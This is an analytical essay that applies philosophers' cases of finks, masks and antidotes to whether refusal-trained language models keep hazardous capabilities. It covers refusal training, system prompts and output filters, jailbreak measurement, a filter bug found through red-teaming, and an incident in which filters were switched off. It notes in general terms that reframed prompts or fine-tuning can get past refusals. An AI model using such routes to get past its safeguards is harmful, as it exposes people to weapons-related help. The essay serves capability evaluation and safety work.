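# Masks, finks and antidotes: does a model that refuses still have the capability?

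## Dispositions and the ways they can be blocked

In philosophy, a disposition is a property that a thing has because of what it would do under certain conditions. The usual example is fragility: a wine glass is fragile, even while it stands untouched in a cupboard, because it would break if someone struck it. The condition that triggers a disposition is called its stimulus, and the response is called its manifestation. For fragility, the stimulus is a blow and the manifestation is breaking. Solubility and a short temper are also dispositions, as are abilities and capacities if the word is used broadly.

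Dispositions include the capabilities of language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers train most of these models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help making a biological weapon. A model that declines every such request may still be able to help. It may also be unable to, either because it never learned the material or because the training that taught it to decline also destroyed what it had learned. Someone who sees only the refusals cannot tell which is true. This matters in practice because a capability that is only blocked can return when somebody removes the block.

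Philosophers have argued for three decades over invented cases in which a thing has a power, meets the condition that should trigger it, and does nothing. The cases began as objections to a definition.

### The simple conditional analysis

Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, called the definition the simple conditional analysis. A thing x is disposed at time t to respond in way r to stimulus s if and only if x would respond in way r were s to happen to it at t. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006). Part of its appeal was that it covered things nobody has tested. Rudolf Carnap had earlier proposed that if a lump is put in water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. His rule gives no answer for a lump that stays dry. The simple conditional analysis does, because it depends on what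 the lump would do if it were put in water.

Lewis thought that a single kind of counterexample had decisively refuted the analysis. If the analysis were true, the fact that a model always declines would be enough to show that it is not disposed to give hazardous help when asked, because it would not give that help if somebody asked.

### Finks

The counterexample comes from C. B. Martin, who published it in 1994 in *Dispositions and Conditionals* after it had circulated by word of mouth for years. An electrical wire is live if it is disposed to conduct current when a conductor touches it. In the version that Hájek quotes in *Minkish dispositions*, the wire starts out dead. A machine called the electro-fink detects when a conductor touches the wire, makes the wire live at once, and keeps it live for as long as the contact lasts. While nothing is touching the wire, it is dead and so lacks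 the disposition, but it is still true that current would flow if a conductor touched it.

Martin then runs the machine on a reverse cycle. The wire starts out live, and the machine makes it dead whenever a conductor touches it. The disposition is present but the conditional is false, so the "if and only if" fails in both directions.

Lewis pointed out that the machine doesn't have to react instantly, because many manifestations take time to complete. He was answering the objection that if the machine needs even a moment to react, current flows during that moment and the conditional comes out true after all, while if it needs no time, the example is magic and nobody should trust their intuitions about it. Suppose the response is a flow of current strong enough and long enough to electrocute someone. Then a machine on the reverse cycle could simply be a fast circuit-breaker. The contact starts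 a process, and the machine removes the disposition before the process can finish. *Unfinkable dispositions* gives an everyday example, an object that is flammable until a person standing ready soaks it with water because a flame has come near.

Another objection is that the wire or the object has only one, more complicated disposition, which is to lose its power as soon as the stimulus arrives. Lewis replied with the example of a sorcerer who is fond of a certain glass. The glass is internally identical to the others from its production line. The sorcerer does nothing to it except watch, but if anyone strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that makes it sturdy before it can break. The other glasses are fragile, so this one is too, and the disposition to protect it belongs to the sorcerer.

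A change of this sort can also come just before the stimulus. Johnston (1992), in *How To Speak of The Colors*, called this altering, and imagined a shy chameleon that is green in the dark but blushes red whenever it senses that somebody is about to look. He also described a real case that comes close to this, rhodopsin, the light-sensitive chemical in the rods of the eye. It is crimson in near darkness, but light bleaches it first yellow and then transparent, so nobody would see the crimson under good light.

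### Masks, antidotes and mimics

In all of these cases the thing itself changes, but Johnston also described a case in which it doesn't. He supposes that fragile glass cups break in three stages: a few molecular bonds break, the cup deforms, and then a great many bonds break together. A packing company puts a support inside the cup that stops it from deforming, so a blow now breaks only a few bonds. The cup would not break if someone struck it, but it is still as fragile as before, and Johnston says that the packing "masks" its fragility.

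Alexander Bird reached a similar conclusion in 1998 using poisons and antidotes, and *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird, 2004) repeats the reasoning. A poison is disposed to kill whoever swallows it. Someone who has also taken an antidote can swallow a fatal dose and live, because the antidote alters the body so that the poison, itself unchanged, does not have its usual effect. According to Bird, a disposition normally needs both some property of the object and suitable surroundings to manifest. A fink removes the property, whereas an antidote makes the surroundings unsuitable. *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk, 2010) recounts another of Bird's examples, a pile of uranium above critical mass. The pile is disposed to undergo a catastrophic chain reaction, but as the radioactivity rises, a safety mechanism lowers in boron rods, which absorb the radiation without changing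 the uranium's own structure.

Masks are common outside philosophy papers. In two examples that *Teleological Dispositions* quotes from the philosopher Michael Fara, street noise keeps a tired person awake, and brakes hold a rubber cylinder still on a slope. It can be hard to tell whether a real case is a mask or a fink. Bird describes an irascible man who thinks anger is a sin and keeps his temper when provoked. He looks calm to the people around him however he does this. If he takes a fast-acting drug that makes him placid, he temporarily removes his irascibility, and the case is a fink. If he bites his tongue, he stays irascible without showing it, and the case is a mask.

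A mimic is the opposite case, in which the outward result appears although the disposition is absent. Lewis's example, which he credits to Daniel Nolan, is the Hater of Styrofoam. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when something hits it, and if the Hater hears the sound, he comes over and tears the dish apart. A dish near him would end up broken if someone struck it, but few people would call it fragile. In Johnston's example, an angel finds a gold chalice so garish that he has decided to shatter it if anybody drops it.

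Lewis thought the styrofoam raised a question about the word "fragile", which was whether breaking has to come about by the direct and standard route to count. He did not treat it as a counterexample. For other words, such as "lethal", the route does not matter. People call HIV a lethal virus even though it mostly kills by disabling the body's defences, so that other infections do the killing. We have to make the same decision about the phrase "able to help with a weapon". If a model with a search tool copies out a protocol that it could never have composed, whether it has the capability or has mimicked it depends on what we meant the phrase to cover.

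### Causal bases and intrinsic properties

What the packed cup keeps and the sorcerer's glass would lose is the causal basis of fragility. Lewis defines this, for a glass, as a property that would join with the striking to cause the breaking. In an ordinary glass it is presumably some feature of the molecular structure. Different fragile things can have different bases. The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports an argument, due to Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson, that there must always be one. Consider an object in a deterministic world, and suppose that somebody knocks it. Either it is already determined that the object will break or it is determined that it will not. If it will not, it is not fragile. If it will, then some condition already in place is sufficient, together with the knock, to cause the breaking, and that condition is the basis. (Philosophers disagree about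 whether the disposition simply is its basis or is the further property of having some basis or other. Lewis stayed neutral, and the cases above come out the same on both views.)

Lewis also held that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that two things that are exactly alike internally and subject to the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. It follows that the sorcerer's glass is fragile, since its unprotected neighbours certainly are. Lewis supports the thesis with the case of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who has a very large brother. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt, but the disposition to hurt such people belongs to the brother, because the brother has the property that would cause the harm.

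Hájek is unconvinced. A match in a kitchen is disposed to light and an exact duplicate in a vacuum is not, so he concludes that dispositions depend on the surroundings. On his view the sorcerer's glass is not disposed to break when struck, though he grants that it is fragile and that the wire on the reverse cycle is live. He objects to the technical formula "disposed to give response r to stimulus s", which he thinks fails to capture what people mean by everyday words such as "fragile". A good part of the disagreement is therefore about that formula, and both men would agree that a thing can keep an ordinary power such as fragility while something outside it is ready to remove that power.

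### Lewis's revised analysis

Lewis used both ideas to repair the definition. His version is long, and he called it an "unlovely mouthful". Slightly reworded, it is this:

Something x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has an intrinsic property B at t that meets the following condition. For some later time t′, if x underwent s at t and kept B until t′, then s and x's having B would together be an x-complete cause of x's giving r. An x-complete cause includes every intrinsic property of x that contributes to the response, though it may leave out factors outside x.

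An x-complete cause is one that leaves out nothing intrinsic to x, although it may leave out things elsewhere in the world.

The sorcerer's glass has a fink that removes its disposition to break. Here B is the glass's molecular structure. If someone struck the glass and it kept B for as long as breaking takes, the striking and B would together cause it to break. The glass therefore counts as disposed to break, which is the correct result, even though the sorcerer would make it lose B if someone struck it. The old analysis considered only what would happen if the glass were struck, so it missed what would happen if the glass were struck and kept B.

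The dead wire has no intrinsic property now that would complete the cause of the current, because the machine supplies the relevant property only after the contact. The word "complete" is needed because the wire is already made of metal, which would be part of the cause of the current once the machine had added the rest. If a partial cause were enough, the dead wire would wrongly count as live. Lewis added this requirement after Martin pointed out a problem of this kind.

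Lewis's repaired analysis still gives the wrong result for masks. It adds the supposition that the packed cup keeps its molecular structure when struck, but the packing does nothing to remove that structure, so the supposition changes nothing. The cup stays whole, and the analysis implies that it is not disposed to break. Likewise, the poison keeps its chemistry and the person who took the antidote survives, so the analysis implies that the poison is not disposed to kill. With mimics, the analysis makes the opposite mistake and attributes a disposition that the object lacks. If the styrofoam dish were struck, it would keep the structure that produces the sound, and that structure would help to cause its destruction, so the dish counts as disposed to break.

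Lewis regarded talk of masks as optional, since one can add "without its antidote" to the description of the stimulus instead. This fits badly with his own claim that dispositions are intrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that an unpacked duplicate of the packed glass is undoubtedly disposed to break when struck. If dispositions are intrinsic, duplicates share them, so the packed glass is disposed to break too. *Improving Bird's antidotes* (2003) similarly concludes that Lewis can escape Bird's cases as they stand, but not if dispositions are intrinsic. Busck Gundersen (2017) reviewed a range of later defences and concluded that none rescues Lewis's analysis.

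Another possible patch is to say that the stimulus would start a process that would end in the manifestation if nothing outside the process interfered. This handles the poison case correctly. *Teleological Dispositions* considers this patch but rejects it because of a concrete block, an example adapted from David Manley and Ryan Wasserman. The block survives any sledgehammer blow except one that hits a single spot with exactly the right force, which is nearly impossible to deliver. By chance, for two seconds, anyone who swung at the block would deliver that blow. The patched analysis implies that the block is disposed to shatter during those two seconds. It seems more natural to say that the block is very tough except at one weak point.

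Hájek's own counterexamples involve no interference. A fragile glass might have a 90% chance of breaking under a given blow and survive by luck, or it might have one strong spot and happen to be struck there. Either way the glass was fragile and did not break. Lewis's revised analysis handles these cases no better than the simple one, because it requires the blow to help cause a breaking, and no breaking occurs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random and can react very differently to two phrasings of one request, so a model that is disposed to comply may still refuse once, by chance or because of the phrasing. Manley and Wasserman proposed that x is disposed to M in condition C if and only if x would M in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of C. This allows for luck and also for masks, since a packed glass would still break in most of the possible situations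 in which someone strikes it. But nobody has a principled way of counting and weighting the cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains.

### Terms, and the parts of a deployed model

This debate produced no agreed definition, but the cases can be distinguished without one. The Stanford Encyclopedia, like many authors, treats "mask" and "antidote" as synonyms. Bird's 1998 definition of an antidote, as *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* reproduces it, covers whatever breaks the causal chain to the response, provided that someone applies it in time. Bird adds in the later paper that one can take an antidote before the poison. In everyday speech the word is looser still, and might include antidotes that work by destroying the poison's power to kill, which would be finks.

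Here, a mask is anything that prevents or reduces a disposition's manifestation while the disposition and its causal basis remain. An antidote is a mask that acts after the stimulus and interrupts the process leading to the manifestation, which is a narrower sense than Bird's. An intrinsic mask is part of the thing whose disposition it blocks, though some philosophers deny that such masks are possible. In writing about chatbots, "mask" can also mean a persona that the model adopts, which is an unrelated sense.

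Authors also disagree about which kind of fink to call "reverse". Martin's reverse cycle takes the disposition away. Schrenk uses "reverse-electro-fink" for the machine that makes a dead wire live. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses "reverse" for one case in one passage and for the other case later. The terms "removing fink" and "conferring fink" avoid the confusion. A removing fink takes a disposition away when the stimulus arrives, and a conferring fink supplies one that was missing.

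A language model consists of its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer fits the weights to an enormous body of text, and most of what a model can do with chemistry or biology comes from this stage. Refusal training later adjusts the same weights so that the model declines harmful requests.

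Other safeguards leave the weights alone. A system prompt is a set of developer instructions placed before the user's text in the model's input. An output filter is separate software, often another model, that checks a response and can block it before the user sees it. A developer can also install software that recognises hazardous requests and passes them to a weaker model. The deployed system includes both the model and these safeguards, so it may lack a capability that the model has. This distinction gives Lewis's thought about duplicates a practical use. He had to imagine an unprotected exact copy of the sorcerer's glass, but a developer can copy the model's weights and run them without the filter.

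The table pairs each safeguard with the philosophers' case it resembles. These pairings are hypotheses based only on surface likeness, and confirming each one would require establishing a fact about the model or the system.

| Safeguard | Case it seems to resemble | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | An intrinsic mask, like packing built into the glass | The basis of the capability is still in the weights, and something else in the same weights blocks the answer |
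| System prompt | Johnston's packed cup, with the mask in place beforehand | The same weights would give the answer if the instructions were absent |
| Output filter | Bird's antidote, in the narrower sense | The model produces the hazardous answer and the filter stops it on the way to the user |
| Handing the request to a weaker model | A removing fink | The deployed system has the capability until the request arrives, and then loses it |

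## Is a refusal a blocked attempt or no attempt at all?

Whether refusal training masks a capability depends on what we take the stimulus for that capability to be. Suppose a model declines a request for a synthesis route to a nerve agent. If the capability is a disposition to supply the route on request, the stimulus occurred and the manifestation did not. As long as the causal basis is still in the weights, something is blocking the response, much as the packing in Johnston's glass cup stops it from breaking when struck. But we could also describe the capability as a disposition to produce a correct route when the model tries to produce one. On this description, the stimulus never occurred because a model that declines has not tried, and the missing route is no more surprising than a glass staying whole in a cupboard.

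Both descriptions fit the same model and transcript, but they lead evaluators to count refusals differently. An evaluator who treats the request as the stimulus counts every refusal as a failure of the capability to show, while one who treats trying as the stimulus sets refusals aside as uninformative.

### Fara's definition of a masked ability

Philosophers have often analysed human abilities in terms of trying. A pianist who declines to play at a party gives nobody reason to doubt that she can. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) describes how G. E. Moore in 1912 analysed "she can do it" as "she would do it if she chose to". Critics replied that people do many things without first choosing to, and some consensus then formed around "if she tried to". According to *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (Turyn, 2026), Michael Fara replaces the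 conditional with a disposition, so that having an ability depends on being disposed to succeed when one tries. On this view, things can mask abilities just as they mask fragility. Handcuffs, for example, stop a person from lifting a weight without taking away the ability to lift it.

Fara set out his conditions for this in 2008, and Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, examines them. Slightly reworded, they say that an agent has a masked ability to do A in circumstances C if and only if:

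1. the agent tries to do A;
2. circumstances C obtain;
3. the agent still has the ability to do A while trying; and
4. the agent does not succeed in doing A.

Turyn gives the example of Ben, an excellent swimmer who is tied to a chair while a child drowns in a lake. His case meets all four conditions: he is trying, since he struggles against the ropes; he is awake and a child needs saving; he can still swim as well as ever; and he fails.

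For the model that declines the nerve-agent request, let C be an ordinary request in clear language. Conditions 2 and 4 hold. Condition 3 may or may not hold, and the refusal is no evidence either way. Condition 1 fails, so by Fara's definition nothing has masked the model's ability, whatever its weights contain. Turyn also adapts the definition to objects by replacing trying with exposure to the stimulus. If the stimulus is a request, condition 1 holds, and whether the ability is masked depends on condition 3, which is what evaluators want to find out.

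Condition 1 may demand too much. Turyn points out that if Ben sees that struggling is useless and sits still, he no longer meets it, so the definition implies that his ability is unmasked, even though the ropes are as tight as before. Similarly, bubble wrap masks the fragility of a glass that nobody ever drops. A model that refuses may be like Ben sitting still.

Turyn's own proposal is, roughly, that a mask is something whose presence makes a disposition less likely to manifest. To test for a mask, we compare cases that hold only the stimulus and the circumstances fixed with cases that also hold the suspected mask fixed. The ropes now count as a mask whether or not Ben struggles, because they lower his chance of reaching the child in the cases where he tries. This is a better answer about Ben, but the answer about refusals still depends on the stimulus. If the stimulus is trying, we compare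 only cases in which the model tries, and training that merely makes trying rarer need not lower the success rate in those cases. If the stimulus is a request, the same training lowers the success rate a great deal and counts as a mask.

Even if the stimulus for a capability is the model's trying, some effects of refusal training could still be masks. A model might write the first few steps of a route and then break off with an apology, or finish the route but leave the temperatures vague. In both cases the model has made an attempt, and its training has made the attempt less successful. Turyn counts such partial interference as masking, since bubble wrap still protects a glass that chips instead of shattering. An evaluator who records only "refused" or "complied" would miss this interference.

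### What it takes for a model to try

Saying that a model tries sounds like a claim about its mind. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin, who published an account of model capabilities in 2024, give the word a much thinner meaning. They identify a model with its architecture and weights, which together compute a function from a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a score for every possible next token. Everything around that function belongs to what they call the background conditions, including the prompt, any filters and the procedure that picks a token on the basis of the scores. Their analysis, with φ standing for some task, comes to this:

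A model is able to do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across queries when the best explanation of its output is that it was directed at doing that task.

They use "trying" as shorthand for the if-clause. They do not claim that models have intentions, and they are not much concerned with whether the condition in the if-clause really counts as trying.

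The clause excludes coincidences. Suppose a user tells a model to answer "57" to every question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is correct, but the model has not added the numbers. Harding and Sharadin suggest a behavioural test: an output counts as directed at a task if it would change when the input changes in ways that matter to the task, and would stay the same when the input changes in ways that don't. A model that is adding will give a different answer if 24 replaces 23, and the same answer if "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model told to say "57" fails the first half of the test because it gives the same answer when the numbers change.

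A stock refusal also fails the test, because it stays the same whichever nerve agent the user names. But a refusal that repeats the compound's name passes if we apply the test literally, since it changes when the compound changes and stays the same when the user merely rewords the question. The underlying standard, the best explanation, still gives the right result. If the user specified a different starting material, a real synthesis route would have to change, but a refusal by name would not. Harding and Sharadin offer the test only as one rough way of applying their analysis. They accept that behaviour alone never settles which explanation is best, and that evaluators may sometimes need to look inside the model.

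They turn the analysis into a protocol. An evaluator decides how to measure success at the task, writes many queries, and runs them under several sets of background conditions, such as different styles of prompt. She applies a test for trying, fixed in advance, to each output and discards the outputs where the model did not try. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under at least one set of conditions. Otherwise, it lacks the capability.

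This procedure discards refusals, but it can also discard answers that a model recites from its training data. Discarding recited answers makes sense for arithmetic, where reciting a sum is no evidence of being able to add, but less sense for weapons, where a memorised protocol may be as dangerous as one the model worked out. A safety evaluator should therefore define the task as supplying a working protocol from any source, so that recitation counts as success.

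Harding and Sharadin apply their account to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of refusal training. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. The verdict is that for most capabilities this preference training leaves the link between trying and succeeding as it was and changes how often the model tries. They use the same distinction to compare two styles of prompting. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt helps, among other things, to get the model to try the task. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, makes success more likely when the model tries, without affecting whether it tries. (A perfect content filter is a different matter, and they describe it as masking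 an ability that the model retains.)

Harding and Sharadin give several reasons to think that a model that refuses still has the capability, some better than others. Preference training changes the weights little compared with earlier training, and the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model's outputs, so it is unlikely to wipe out broad knowledge of chemistry. But a small change could still damage one narrow capability, and refusal training targets hazardous answers most strongly. A stronger reason is that suitable prompts get models to give answers they normally refuse. A model could hardly supply a correct synthesis route that it had lost, unless the prompt contained it. Harding and Sharadin also mention that further fine-tuning easily undoes the refusal training.

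### Five attempts out of a hundred

The choice of stimulus can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose an evaluator puts 100 hazardous queries to a model under one set of background conditions, and the model refuses 95, tries on 5 and succeeds on 4. If the stimulus is a request, the success rate is 4%. If the stimulus is an attempt by the model, the evaluator drops the 95 refusals and the rate is 4 out of 5, or 80%.

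A third figure is how often the model tries, which is 5%. Some research on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusal training) measures something close to this. In work from 2023 that Harding and Sharadin discuss, Zou and colleagues counted a test as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt at the harmful task. The three figures are connected, since 5% of 80% is 4%. A developer who reports that refusal training cut successful answers from 80% to 4% might therefore have changed only how often the model tries.

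The 4% is a fair estimate of how often a user who asks in this way will get working help. The 80% is meant to measure what the model can do when it tries, but five attempts are far too few to establish that. The standard 95% confidence interval for 4 successes in 5 attempts runs from about 28% to over 99%. A model that succeeds on half of its attempts would get at least 4 out of 5 about 19% of the time. With 80 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would narrow to between 71% and 87%.

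Even a larger number of attempts might mislead, because the queries a model attempts depend on which ones it refuses. The five it tried may have looked the most innocent, and they may also have been the easiest. If it had tried the other 95 as well, its success rate on the full set could have been anywhere from 4%, if it failed on all of them, to 99%, if it succeeded on all of them. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries only a narrow range of queries, and suggest that measures of its internal states may then be more useful.

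Searching for the best background conditions can also greatly overstate what a model can do if the evaluator reports only the best prompt's score. If she tries 20 prompts with five attempts each, and the model's true success rate is 50% under all of them, the chance that at least one prompt will score 4 out of 5 or better is about 98%. She should therefore rerun the best prompt on new queries.

### A model that never tries

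Harding and Sharadin raise the hardest case for their own account, in which preference training works so well that the model never tries to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. They think we would want to say that the training had removed the ability. But it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and in that case their analysis implies that it has the ability. They are not sure that this conditional is either definitely true or definitely false, because their notion of trying is so thin. Their protocol doesn't help, because a model that never tries gives the evaluator no outputs to score.

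Never having tried and failed is not enough for the model to pass. A program that picks every word at random never tries to do anything in Harding and Sharadin's sense, so by that standard it would be able to do everything.

The same problem arises for people. In an example from Keith Lehrer, which Kittle retells, somebody offers Larry a bowl of red candy, but he has a pathological aversion to it and is unable to try to take a piece. If he did try, he would succeed, yet it seems wrong to say that he can take one. *Dispositional Abilities* (Whittle 2010) gives the example of a man in a coma who would walk if he chose to. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan 2016) explains why such a conditional is true. The man would have to be conscious to try to walk, and if he were conscious he could walk.

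The perfectly trained model raises a similar problem. If no prompt ever leads it to try, the nearest situation in which it tries is presumably one in which it has different weights. But Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its weights, so the conditional would be about a different model. That is a good reason to doubt that we can learn anything from it about what the original model can do.

The amendment they consider comes from Mandelkern and colleagues. On that view, a person can φ if and only if some action is practically available to her such that she would φ if she tried to do it. That action does not have to be φ-ing itself. Taking a piece of candy is not practically available to Larry, so he can't do it. Typically, an action is available if the person could reasonably decide on it as a way of reaching the goal or of avoiding it, which requires knowing that it would work. Mandelkern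 and colleagues illustrate this with Lizzie, who has one press and faces 100 buttons, one of which wins a prize, but doesn't know which. She can press any button, including the winning one, but it is not clearly true that she can win the prize.

Harding and Sharadin say they could adopt this amendment if they needed it, and they measure availability by probability. An action is available to a model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. This drops the knowledge requirement, which is probably an improvement for safety purposes. Suppose a model refuses every plain request for the nerve agent but writes out the route when asked to complete a certain piece of code. Completing the code is available to the model, and the route appears as a result, so the amended account can count the model as able to supply the route. Unlike Lizzie, who gets only one press,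 a person attacking a model can try thousands of prompts.

There is no obvious point at which an action becomes too improbable to be available. If a model tries on one request in a million, somebody who automates a million independent requests has about a 63% chance of getting at least one attempt. The usual formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities also gives every token a probability above zero. So in practice, "never tries" has to mean that the model tries too rarely for anybody to exploit it.

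Kittle argues that the amendment fails even for people. Larry might not know about his phobia, so he could think it over and decide in favour of a piece of red candy, yet still be unable to try to take one. Taking the candy would then be practically available to him, and the analysis would wrongly imply that he can do it. Kittle sees a deeper difficulty in that philosophers who rely on trying usually equate it with acting. Any condition strong enough to settle whether Larry can try would already be an account of what it is to be able to act, so the conditional would add nothing. Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, similarly object that recent conditional accounts take the ability to perform basic actions for granted. They think this is acceptable in a theory of what sentences about ability mean, but not in an explanation of what ability is.

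Harding and Sharadin's analysis is less open to the charge of circularity, since the probability of an output is not itself an ability. But if having a capability requires that the model be likely to try when asked plainly, then ordinary refusal training removes capabilities, and their verdict on preference training is wrong. They can avoid this result because their analysis requires only that the model be likely to try under some set of background conditions. An ordinary model that refuses still has the capability if some prompt makes it likely to try, while the perfectly trained model lacks it because no such prompt exists.

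Whittle would probably describe the ordinary model more cautiously. She distinguishes global abilities, which people can exercise in a good range of circumstances, from local ones, which are tied to particular circumstances. Sally has the global ability to sing, but she lacks the local ability to sing in front of her aunt, because she freezes when her aunt is there. Someone who can clear a five-foot bar only in one fortunate set of circumstances has only a local ability. A model that gives the route only in response to a single strange prompt resembles this jumper. The distinction is little reassurance about safety, because anyone who learns the prompt can recreate the circumstances by typing it in.

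The amended analysis still has an awkward consequence. Suppose two models refuse every request for the nerve agent under every possible prompt, but the weights of one still contain everything needed to produce the route, while the other never learned it. We can't tell them apart by prompting, and the amended analysis implies that neither has the capability. If we take the request as the stimulus and ask about the causal basis, we can say that the first model has a masked capability and the second has none, provided that intrinsic masks are possible. The difference would matter to anyone who could alter the weights. So the request seems to be the better stimulus for deciding whether a hazardous capability is still there, although counting a model's answers won't always settle this.

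### Difficulty and incentives

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, instead treat capabilities and propensities as two families of dispositions, distinguished by what makes the behaviour more or less likely. A capability varies with the demands of the task, and a propensity varies with the incentives in the situation. To measure either, the evaluator keeps the system fixed, varies the context and estimates p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given the features of the context π and the properties of the system θ.

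One of their examples is arithmetic. The evaluator varies the number of steps in a problem, the length of the numbers and the complexity of the carrying, and records how the chance of a correct answer changes. The result is a curve or a surface instead of a single score. It might show that a model is reliable up to six steps and poor beyond that. Their example of a propensity is honesty under pressure, although they propose to record whether the model gives instructions it is not supposed to give. The evaluator varies how far the user justifies the request morally, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether there are signs that somebody is monitoring the conversation.

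On this account a model can have a low propensity to give hazardous help and a high capability to do so. This is close to Harding and Sharadin's verdict on preference training, and it does not require deciding whether a refusal was an attempt. But that question matters when an evaluator tries to measure the capability, because a refusal and a failed attempt both count as cases in which the behaviour did not occur. If she varies the difficulty of the chemistry but always asks plainly, a model that refuses will score near zero at every level, as an incompetent one would. To see any effect of difficulty, she has to find incentives under which the model tries, which is much the same as finding the right background conditions in Harding and Sharadin's protocol.

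Voudouris and colleagues recognise that there may be no safe or ethical way to do this. A system might be able to produce a harmful synthesis route but never show that ability in any permissible test. They propose measuring performance on harmless tasks that share the relevant structure and then extrapolating, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. For example, an evaluator might test a model on harmless syntheses of increasing length and use the results to estimate how it would do on a nerve agent with the same number of steps. Unlike Harding and Sharadin's protocol, this could provide evidence about a model that never tries.

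Extrapolation is so far only a proposal. Voudouris and colleagues give toy illustrations without experimental results, and they say the main scientific challenge is finding measures of difficulty that apply to both the harmless and the dangerous tasks. Extrapolation also assumes that nothing has affected performance on the dangerous task alone. If a developer removed papers on nerve agents from the training data, or if refusal training damaged that one area of knowledge, the model could have the general skills to do very well on the harmless syntheses but lack the particular facts it needs to produce the hazardous one.

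## Output filters and system prompts: safeguards outside the weights

An output filter is a mask whether we take the stimulus to be the user's request or the model's attempt to answer it. Suppose a user gets past a model's refusal training and the model writes out a synthesis route, but separate software blocks the text before the user sees it. Both the request and the attempt occurred, and the model's weights are unchanged.

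*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the research institute GovAI, separates model-level safeguards, such as training, from deployment-level ones, such as monitoring. Filters and system prompts are both deployment-level safeguards, since a developer can add or remove either without retraining the model. They work differently, and filters are the simpler case.

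### Where a filter can act

An input filter may check a hazardous request before the model receives it. If the filter blocks the request, the stimulus has reached the deployed system but not the model, as when someone catches a hammer before it hits the glass.

If the request gets through, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Some filters score the text as it is written and stop the answer once the score passes a threshold. This is the closest match to Bird's antidote, since the filter acts after the model has received the request and begun to write the route. The match is imperfect because the user may already have read the opening lines.

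Other filters withhold an answer after the model has finished writing it. Such a filter prevents the manifestation if that means giving the user a correct route, but if it means writing the route, the filter acts too late and only hides the result. Whether the user receives the route is usually what matters for safety, although the hazardous text did exist briefly on the developer's machines.

A filter can fail if it stops a harmful answer too late. The AI company Anthropic paid outsiders to attack an early version of its filters, and one of them seemed to have found a method that defeated the system completely. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cause was a software error, which could let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the filter had recognised a harmful answer.

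### The perfect filter

Harding and Sharadin imagine a content filter that blocks a certain kind of harmful output every time the model is about to produce it. They conclude that the model and filter together lack the ability to produce such output, while the model itself keeps a general ability that it cannot exercise in this deployment. They compare the model to a person standing next to a vase in thick, well-secured bubble wrap, who is still able to break vases but can't break that one.

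Turyn similarly insists on distinguishing a glass from the glass together with its packing. The glass itself has a disposition to break, which the packing masks. The larger object, made up of the glass and its packing, is not disposed to break, so it has no such disposition to mask. If we did not separate the glass from the larger object, we could not tell a masked disposition from a missing one. For the same reason, the question "can this AI help to make a nerve agent?" can have two correct answers, yes for the model and no for the deployed system. A regulator needs the answer for whichever one she is regulating.

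People often confuse what a deployed system can do with what the model's weights make possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether an AI system can be misused to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. This is true of deployed systems, but it is true of the weights only if the safeguards change them, which a filter doesn't do. In the same month, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. Such a pause makes sense if the developer believes the model has the capability and doubts that the safeguards around it are good enough.

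Anthropic also accidentally ran its models without their bioweapon filters from May 2025 to April 2026, for all traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and converse with the models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, attributes this to a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access to the models without these filters.

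The company later had one of its models search everything people had typed during those months, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses. Because the search covered what people typed, these figures are better evidence of how often someone supplied the stimulus than of how often the model gave a dangerous answer. But throughout the eleven months, the contractors' version of the system was more strongly disposed to give such answers than the public version, regardless of how few people asked.

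### A definition for filters that leak

No real filter is perfect, so a useful definition of a mask has to allow for partial success, as Turyn's does. Turyn proposed it in response to six problems, most of which have counterparts in filters.

The actuality problem is that a mask can be in place even if the stimulus never comes, as when a filter is installed but nobody asks for anything hazardous that day. The probability problem is that a result may be missing by chance. When a fair coin lands heads, nothing has masked its disposition to land tails. Similarly, a model can get a synthesis route wrong by bad luck, without any interference. The degree problem is that a mask may let a weaker result through, as a filter does when it stops an answer midway.

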